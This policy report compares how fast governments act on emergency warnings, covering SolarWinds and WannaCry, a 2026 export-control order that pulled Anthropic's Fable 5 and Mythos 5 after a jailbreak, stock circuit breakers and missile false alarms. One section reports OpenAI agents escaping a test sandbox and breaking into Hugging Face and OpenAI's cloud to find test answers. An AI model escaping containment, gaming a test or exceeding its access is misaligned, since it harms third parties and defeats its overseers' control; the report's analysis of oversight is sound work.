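To stop malware by order, a government needs each computer's owner to hear about the danger, believe it and act. It has no equivalent of the FAA Command Center in Virginia, which reached nearly every airliner on September 11, 2001. In most cases officials do not know which companies run the vulnerable software.

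They also lack the legal authority to compel every organization to act. The SolarWinds directive bound federal civilian agencies, but CISA could only urge companies and local governments to follow it. Five days later, ASDWA, an association of state drinking water officials, was still advising water utilities to pay attention to the directive (*CISA issues Emergency Directive in Response to SolarWinds Hack*, 2020). Manfra described cooperation between the US government and private industry as "entirely voluntary". NHS Digital had a similar problem with NHS trusts, even though they were public bodies.

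A law could require owners to install urgent patches, but some could not comply. In 2017 some NHS scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating, and only the manufacturers could change the scanners' software. Hospitals could disconnect those machines, but then doctors elsewhere could not see the scans. Giving officials direct access to private computers would work faster, but it would also create a target for hackers and let one mistake by an official disable thousands of machines.

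Some private companies do have ways to counter an attack. Microsoft can protect millions of computers with one patch, and it issued one for Windows XP immediately after WannaCry. In December 2017 Microsoft, Facebook and other companies shut down accounts that North Korean hackers were using and disrupted their operations. Bossert praised them for acting "without any direction by the U.S. government". Hutchins also had a way to counter WannaCry, because every copy checked the same address, and he needed nobody's permission to register it. A government that wants to stop an attack quickly may therefore do best to contact the few companies that can act on many machines at once. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were also running on private computers.

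Software makers can be slow too. In August 2026 CISA ordered agencies to fix a flaw that hackers were already exploiting in Zimbra, an email and collaboration program. The developer had taken almost a month to issue a patch after disclosing the flaw, according to *CISA orders agencies to fix exploited Zimbra vulnerability* (Geller, 2026).

### Deadlines and reporting rules in 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA shortened the deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a standing order, sets each deadline by how much risk the flaw poses (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The deadline can be as short as three days, and iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* links the change to growing threats from AI. Under the order, a flaw triggers a deadline according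 to preset rules, so officials do not have to negotiate a new one each time.

The government set a deadline of this kind in October, when hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The order was reported by Tuesday 27 October, and agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). Other PHP users could still decide when to install them.

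Agencies may not meet a short deadline. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies had missed a deadline in one of CISA's cloud security directives. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks 2026) reports that the inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of power to make agencies comply. That directive was not an emergency order, and changing cloud settings takes more work than unplugging Orion. Even so, CISA's orders to other agencies, though legally binding, are weaker in practice than Ben Sliney's order to land every aircraft.

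The government has moved much more slowly on requiring private companies to report cyber incidents. After SolarWinds and a 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which the President signed on 15 March 2022. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), companies that provide essential services will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. This requirement can't take effect until CISA writes a detailed rule.

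The rule was due in autumn 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed that date, and a lapse in its department's funding caused further delay. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reported that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and that it was still uncertain which companies the rule would cover. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, more than four and a half years after the law and almost six years after the attack that helped prompt the law.

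The rule would make warnings depend less on a victim's willingness to come forward, and one company's report could alert others with the same problem. It would not have helped during the nine months when the SolarWinds breach went undetected, because companies cannot report a break-in they have not noticed. The 72-hour deadline is also too slow for malware like NotPetya.

Until the rule takes effect, the government depends mainly on companies volunteering what they know. Congress encouraged this in 2015 with a law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. In November 2026 business groups were asking Congress to renew the law for another ten years, calling the need urgent because of threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

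## The United States government's responses to two AI emergencies in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to the AI company Anthropic, and within five hours two of its most capable models were offline everywhere. Officials feared people could use the models for hacking, although many security experts thought the danger was slight. In July, agents made by another AI company, OpenAI, broke into the systems of a third company, Hugging Face. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) Nobody disputed the break-in, but the White House first responded publicly by saying it was monitoring the situation.

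### Anthropic and the government before the order

Anthropic first released a model called Mythos in April 2026 to only a small group of companies, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, which were supposed to repair their systems before hackers gained similar tools. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that trust suffered when the company then added about 50 names. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it cut off access soon after officials asked.

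The administration threatened export controls over that episode about two weeks before it imposed them, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. These controls restrict what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. The National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Anthropic's next release, so officials had chosen export controls before anyone reported a fault in the new model.

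Relations between the administration and Anthropic were also poor because the company had refused earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court.

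The government had no binding procedure for judging new models. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked agencies to set up a voluntary procedure through which companies could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. The White House had until 1 August to publish the details. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the order expressly avoided mandatory licensing.

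Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. American and British officials had helped test these safeguards before the release, which Anthropic says the US government explicitly approved. The day after the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

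### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

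Other reports make the warning look less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m., according to a person at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

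| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | 11 June, Amazon tells officials | 12 June, morning, officials ask Anthropic to act | Overnight |
| Decision time | 12 June, morning | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Several hours |
| Execution time | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Order to lifting of controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |

The whole response took about a day, roughly as long as regulators took to close Silicon Valley Bank once the run on it began. The warning delay would be longer if measured from the earlier threat of export controls, but that threat concerned who was using Mythos, not whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

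### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under the *deemed export* rule in US export law, an American company that gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in California is treated as having exported it to that employee's home country. The Commerce Department applied the same idea to AI. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

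Anthropic could safely comply that evening only by shutting out everyone. It had never asked users for passports and had no reliable way to check their nationality. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. The order took effect immediately, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

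In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the result a global kill switch. Officials probably foresaw this result, because they had asked Anthropic to take down both models that afternoon. But the law they used restricts exports, so it gave them only an indirect way to cut off American users.

The order's legal form explains much of its speed. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify one company privately that it needs a licence from that moment on, without first having to publish a draft rule or invite comments. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy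 departments normally review companies' applications for export licences.

Commerce clearly had the power to send such letters, but it is doubtful whether it could use one for this purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection. The deemed export rule applies when a company *releases* technology to a foreigner, and under Commerce's own earlier guidance, being able to access technology does not count as a release. Users send Fable 5 questions and receive answers, but they never see the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work.

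Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal its technology, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. But the essay notes that the deemed export rule exempts compiled programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence work in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

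Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. However, the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to the remote use of American technology, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

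A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little time to rule. When Swiss officials cancelled Credit Suisse's bonds over a weekend, judges took two and a half years to find the order unlawful.

### What officials and Anthropic said about that Friday

David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. By this account, Anthropic cared more about keeping its product on sale than about safety.

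In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic described the order as sudden and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. A person close to Anthropic also denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

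Both sides could be right about the timing. The 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., and officials say they had spent the morning pleading with the company. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but Anthropic may not have known that officials considered it a national security threat until they gave it a deadline. Their main disagreement is whether Anthropic refused to act or was still arguing that it had nothing serious to fix. Most of these details come from unnamed people with a reason to defend their own side.

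The published evidence favours Anthropic on how large the danger was. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ask every day. Nearly 80 security experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it named, including Anthropic's smallest, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

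However, Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and ran the later tests itself. The government has not published its own analysis. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's specialists were less worried than the letter implied, at least by the end of June.

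Officials had a stronger argument than the jailbreak itself, because a harmless gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be a sign of more serious ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of those abilities. But no company knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that applied this reasoning consistently would have to stop every comparable release. An administration official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as threats because none had reached Mythos's level.

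Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would make the order easier to justify, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in its talks with the company.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. On 18 June a group of House members wrote to Lutnick to ask about the action, which they called a significant new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

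Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. He let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Until then, the order had barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models the company was trying to fix. This may have slowed the work, and Rozenshtein had warned of the problem three days after the order was issued.

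Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to:

- give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
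- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with other companies on a shared, voluntary safety standard.

Besides the repair, the order gave the government leverage over companies. Ten days earlier, the government had asked them to cooperate voluntarily. After the order, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

### A cooperative company and a disputed danger

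The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Customers used them over the internet and never had copies, so Anthropic alone could cut off every customer in an evening. In 2017, by contrast, NHS Digital could only ask hospitals to install a patch. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, anyone with enough computing power could have kept running them.

Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a criminal case would have been very damaging. It disagreed with the order but complied within hours and then negotiated. The episode therefore gives a good estimate of how quickly a company can withdraw a model from customers when it chooses to obey, but it is little help in estimating how long officials would need if a company delayed, hid what it was doing, or went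 to court first.

The order also did not stop Anthropic from working on the models. It required an export licence for foreigners, but American employees could still run a model inside the company or use it to build the next one. That was reasonable when the government feared that hackers would misuse a public product. A government worried about losing control of the models would also need to stop the company from using them, and the models would have to be unable to resist. The June order did not test whether a government could stop internal use or whether the models could resist.

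Experts disputed the danger, so it is hard to call the speed of the response a success. If the experts were right, the government cut hundreds of millions of people off from a tool for 18 days to prevent very little harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Some of the people who lost access were trying to find and repair flaws in their own software. If the officials were right, a pause of less than three weeks was a small sacrifice. Waiting another day or two for CAISI to check Amazon's report against other models might have settled the question, since Anthropic's own comparison later relied on that same check.

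The order could also make future warnings less likely. Anthropic had told officials about the release in advance and let them test the model, but still lost the model three days after launch. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might become less open with the government as a result. Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched". Companies may instead report problems sooner so that they can fix them before a deadline arrives, but there is little evidence yet for either outcome.

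### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July, agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

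Earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These signs do not count as a credible warning to the government, because there is no report that anyone told officials about them.

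Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to Forlini, Reuters identified the agency as the FBI, but the FBI declined to comment and the date of Hugging Face's report is not public.

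OpenAI's staff did not begin to realise that their agents had escaped until the weekend of 18 and 19 July. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI (2026)).

| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection inside OpenAI | Late May, first signs | 18–19 July, staff see that agents had escaped | About 7 weeks |
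| Attack to report | 9 July | By 16 July, Hugging Face has told law enforcement | Up to 7 days |
| Report to White House response | By 16 July | 23 July | A week or more |
| Report to first known subpoena | By 16 July | Week of 24 August | More than 5 weeks |
| Report to California's lawsuit | By 16 July | 16 November | At least 4 months |

As in the SolarWinds attack, much of the delay came before the right people understood what was happening. Even a very quick government could not have stopped the break-in, because it had ended before Hugging Face published the news. Such a government might have prevented the events of 19 July, but only if officials had known by then that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

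### Official action after the disclosure

On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed new laws the same day, including one that would let federal officials order a shutdown. When reporters asked Trump about controls on AI the following week, he said of the people running the companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*).

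OpenAI took the first steps itself. By 28 July it had shut down the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking, encrypted it, and barred its researchers from using it. It also tightened its test environments and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack, and arranged for the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved.

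State officials were the first in the United States known to use legal powers against OpenAI. In the week of 24 August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Other states asked it to keep its internal documents. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the company on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

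California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices the state calls unlawful, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation.

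The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court, but it replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta both admitted after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Their admissions suggest that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, which makes it more serious for governments.

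European regulators moved at a similar pace. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

None of these official steps had taken an OpenAI model out of use by early December.

### Why the more doubtful threat met the faster response

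| | Anthropic's models, June | OpenAI's agents, July |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | A jailbreak whose importance experts disputed | A confirmed break-in at another company |
| Where the models were running | On a public service | In an internal test |
| First known binding official act | Export-control order, about a day after the warning | Alabama's subpoena, more than five weeks after the report |
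| What stopped the models | Anthropic, under a federal order | Hugging Face's defences, then OpenAI's own decision |

Some of the difference between the two responses was reasonable. In June, Anthropic's model was on sale, so each day of use added risk if the officials were right about the danger. Anthropic had also rejected the officials' request, so they had to either use their legal powers or back down. In July, the attack was over by the time anyone in government is known to have heard about it, and OpenAI shut down the prototype without an order.

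The available law also suited the first case better. Export controls apply to what a company shares with foreigners, and Fable 5 had users worldwide. The controls don't suit the case of an American company testing its own model on its own computers well. Lutnick could perhaps have restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI had named, which was released to the public in July. But OpenAI had switched off some of that model's safeguards for the test, so the attack was weak evidence of what ordinary customers could do with the model.

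Critics suspected that politics mattered more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, while Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. But the administration had also put one of OpenAI's models through reviews in June that the company called unsustainable. In late July OpenAI was still seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). That meant officials could pressure the company without issuing an order, though it is not known whether they did.

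The earlier quarrels probably sped up the June response, even if they did not cause it. Officials had spent weeks discussing export controls and already distrusted Anthropic's judgement, so Amazon's call gave them a reason to use a power they already had. In July they faced an unfamiliar kind of accident at a company that was cooperating, and they had no set threshold for stepping in. They also depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face for most of what they knew. After the attack, LawAI argued that voluntary reports from companies were not enough, and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and a government response planned before the next incident.

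## What separated the fast responses from the slow ones

Seventeen emergency responses between 1986 and 2026 have dates for most of the steps from warning to effect. Taiwan began checking passengers on the day it received its warning, while depositors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) got their guarantee 16 months after supervisors found the bank's main weakness.

| Case | First credible warning | Acceptance | Binding order | Effect | Warning delay | Decision time | Execution time |
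|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, evacuation of Pripyat | 26 Apr 1986, 1:23 a.m. | Night of 26–27 Apr | 27 Apr, before 2 p.m. | 27 Apr, about 5 p.m. | About a day | Up to half a day | About 3 hours |
| 11 September, landing order | 11 Sep 2001, 8:28 a.m. | 9:03 a.m. | 9:42 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | 35 minutes | 39 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Bank capital under TARP | 14 Mar 2008 | 15 Sep | 3 Oct | 28 Oct | 6 months | 18 days | 25 days |
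| Loan to AIG | 12 Sep 2008 | 15 Sep | 16 Sep | By 17 Sep | 3 days | 1 day | Under a day |
| Fukushima, first evacuation | 11 Mar 2011, 4:45 p.m. | 7:03 p.m. | 9:23 p.m. | Unknown | 2 hours 18 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | Unknown |
| WannaCry, English hospitals | 17 Mar 2017 | 12 May | None | None | 8 weeks | No order | No order |
| Wuhan lockdown | 27 Dec 2019 | 20 Jan 2020 | 23 Jan, 2 a.m. | 23 Jan, 10 a.m. | 24 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
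| Taiwan, flight checks | 31 Dec 2019 | Same day | Same day | Same day | None | Same day | Same day |
| Italy, national lockdown | 30 Jan 2020 | 21 Feb | 9 Mar | 10 Mar | 22 days | 17 days | About a day |
| Britain, lockdown | 30 Jan 2020 | 13 Mar | 23 Mar | 24 Mar | 43 days | 10 days | Overnight |
| California, lockdown | 30 Jan 2020 | 13 Mar | 19 Mar | Within hours | 43 days | 6 days | Hours |
| SolarWinds directive | 13 Dec 2020 | Same day | Same night | Due by noon, 14 Dec | Hours | Hours | Under a day |
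| Freeze of Russia's reserves | Nov 2021 | 24 Feb 2022 | 28 Feb | 28 Feb | About 3 months | 4 days | Hours |
| SVB, deposit guarantee | 2 Nov 2021 | 9 Mar 2023 | 12 Mar | 13 Mar | 16 months | 3 days | Overnight |
| Sale of Credit Suisse | Oct 2022 | 15 Mar 2023 | 19 Mar | 20 Mar | About 5 months | 4 days | Overnight |
| Anthropic's models | 11 Jun 2026 | 12 Jun, morning | 12 Jun, 5:21 p.m. | 12 Jun, about 10 p.m. | Overnight | Several hours | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
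| OpenAI's agents | By 16 Jul 2026 | Unclear | Week of 24 Aug | No model withdrawn by order | Over 5 weeks, including decision | Unclear | None |

The warning delay was the longest interval in ten of the 14 cases with all three intervals, and probably in Anthropic's case too. It made up about four-fifths of the time between the warning and Britain's lockdown, and 99% of the time it took to protect SVB's depositors. Ten of the 14 decisions took four days or less. Execution took about a day or less in every case except TARP, the American bank rescue law, though a lockdown took another week or more to slow the epidemic.

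Hindsight exaggerates some of the warning delays. The supervisors who criticised SVB in 2021 were not predicting a run, and there is no delay if we count from the run itself. Western governments also used the three months before the invasion of Ukraine to prepare sanctions. But the warning delay was the longest interval even where the starting date is hard to dispute. The delay at Chernobyl began after the reactor had exploded, and the delays in Italy, Britain and California are counted only from the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency.

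### Seven possible causes of speed

| Possible cause | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Standing protocol | Taiwan used procedures it had built after SARS | The hijacking protocol of 2001 got no fighter to any of the four planes in time |
| Standing authority | A 2015 law let officials order agencies to disconnect SolarWinds software overnight | Local Soviet leaders had the power to evacuate Pripyat but waited for Moscow |
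| Ready lever | A few custodians could freeze Russia's reserves | The EU could have frozen the same reserves in 2014 but did not |
| One decision-maker | Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft to land | The SVB guarantee took two board votes, a cabinet secretary and the President, and was ready in three days |
| Few parties to instruct | The US government had to instruct only Anthropic | OpenAI was also a single company, but it received no known binding order for five weeks |
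| Visible harm | The second plane hit the World Trade Center on live television | Taiwan acted before it had a single case |
| Action that is cheap to undo | Agencies could reconnect SolarWinds software later | Ireland guaranteed its banks overnight and could not easily withdraw the promise |

None of the seven conditions guaranteed a fast response, and governments sometimes acted quickly without one or more of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. Sliney, for example, had authority, the means to act, familiar orders and a visible attack, so nobody can tell from that morning how much each contributed. Seventeen hand-picked cases are enough to show that no one condition always suffices, but not to estimate how much each speeds up a response.

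A lever and a short list of recipients shorten execution, while standing authority and a single decision-maker shorten the decision. In most cases, both stages were already shorter than the warning delay. That delay usually ended when the harm became visible, as when depositors ran or hospitals filled up, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

Taiwan avoided that delay because its checks were cheap and it had prepared them in advance. A cheap measure does not help if nobody is ready to carry it out. After Chernobyl, for example, Soviet officials failed to apply a milk ban properly.

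### How stock exchanges set their triggers

Stock exchanges have more experience with automatic triggers than most governments do. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading when share prices fall by a set amount, which gives buyers time to work out what shares are worth. The American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, with its value at the previous day's close:

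- After a fall of 7%, trading stops for 15 minutes.
- After a fall of 13%, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- After a fall of 20%, it stops for the rest of the day.

The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen at most once a day. If the index had closed at 3,000 the day before, trading would stop at 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchange representatives and industry advisers, explains how the circuit breaker works. A computer checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index falls past a threshold, and the exchanges then halt trading in every share. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is an emergency, because the exchanges decided that when they chose the thresholds.

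A 7% fall in the index stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the index had fallen that far one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the same index had to stop trading by hand. That took about a minute longer, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during the delay.

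Rehearsals also helped. The system's operators test it four times a year, and while preparing for a 2019 test they found that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020.

It is less clear how much the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became steadier after trading resumed, but many of its members were assessing their own system, and nobody knows how the same days would have gone without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used detailed trading records, found that prices swung more just after reopening, but also that the halts brought in buyers for the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped on balance.

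The exchanges needed several attempts to find workable thresholds. They introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. In October 1997 the rule stopped trading for half an hour after a fall of only 4.5%. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached the next threshold, about 7%, and the market closed for the day. Regulators concluded that the thresholds were too low, and many in the industry thought they were also too close together. In 1998 the exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so in 2012 the exchanges adopted the present levels.

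China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, with thresholds close to those that had failed in the United States in 1997. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move ended it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. On 4 January, the first trading day, prices reached the 5% threshold just after 1 p.m. and plunged again when trading resumed, according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). On 7 January the circuit breaker closed the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

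The thresholds were so close together that investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell at once, which pushed prices towards the next halt. Traders call this the *magnet effect*, though studies disagree about it. A spokesman for the regulator denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

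The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at the American thresholds. The index fell 6.1% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold.

An automatic trigger can therefore remove nearly all of the warning delay and decision time, but a badly chosen one can make the emergency worse. American exchanges could correct their mistakes because a bad halt did limited damage and they had decades to adjust the rule. Officials who set a trigger for a rarer or deadlier event may not get the chance to correct a bad one.

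### The price of a fast trigger

Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines could have arrived sooner. American officers therefore had to respond to very weak signs of an attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, described for the US Senate how they did so in three stages:

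1. Duty officers at four command posts compared their data in a *missile display conference*.
2. If the threat looked possible, senior commanders joined a *threat assessment conference* and could take steps to protect their forces.
3. If the threat persisted, a *missile attack conference* would bring in the President.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 at the first stage to evaluate possible threats to North America. None of those threats was an attack, so a rule that treated each one as an attack would have been wrong 147 times. Four alarms reached the second stage, and none ever reached the third.

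The most alarming of the four came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Jimmy Carter about the incident. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing, and in under six minutes they had ruled out an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the President's emergency command plane had taken off, though the President was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

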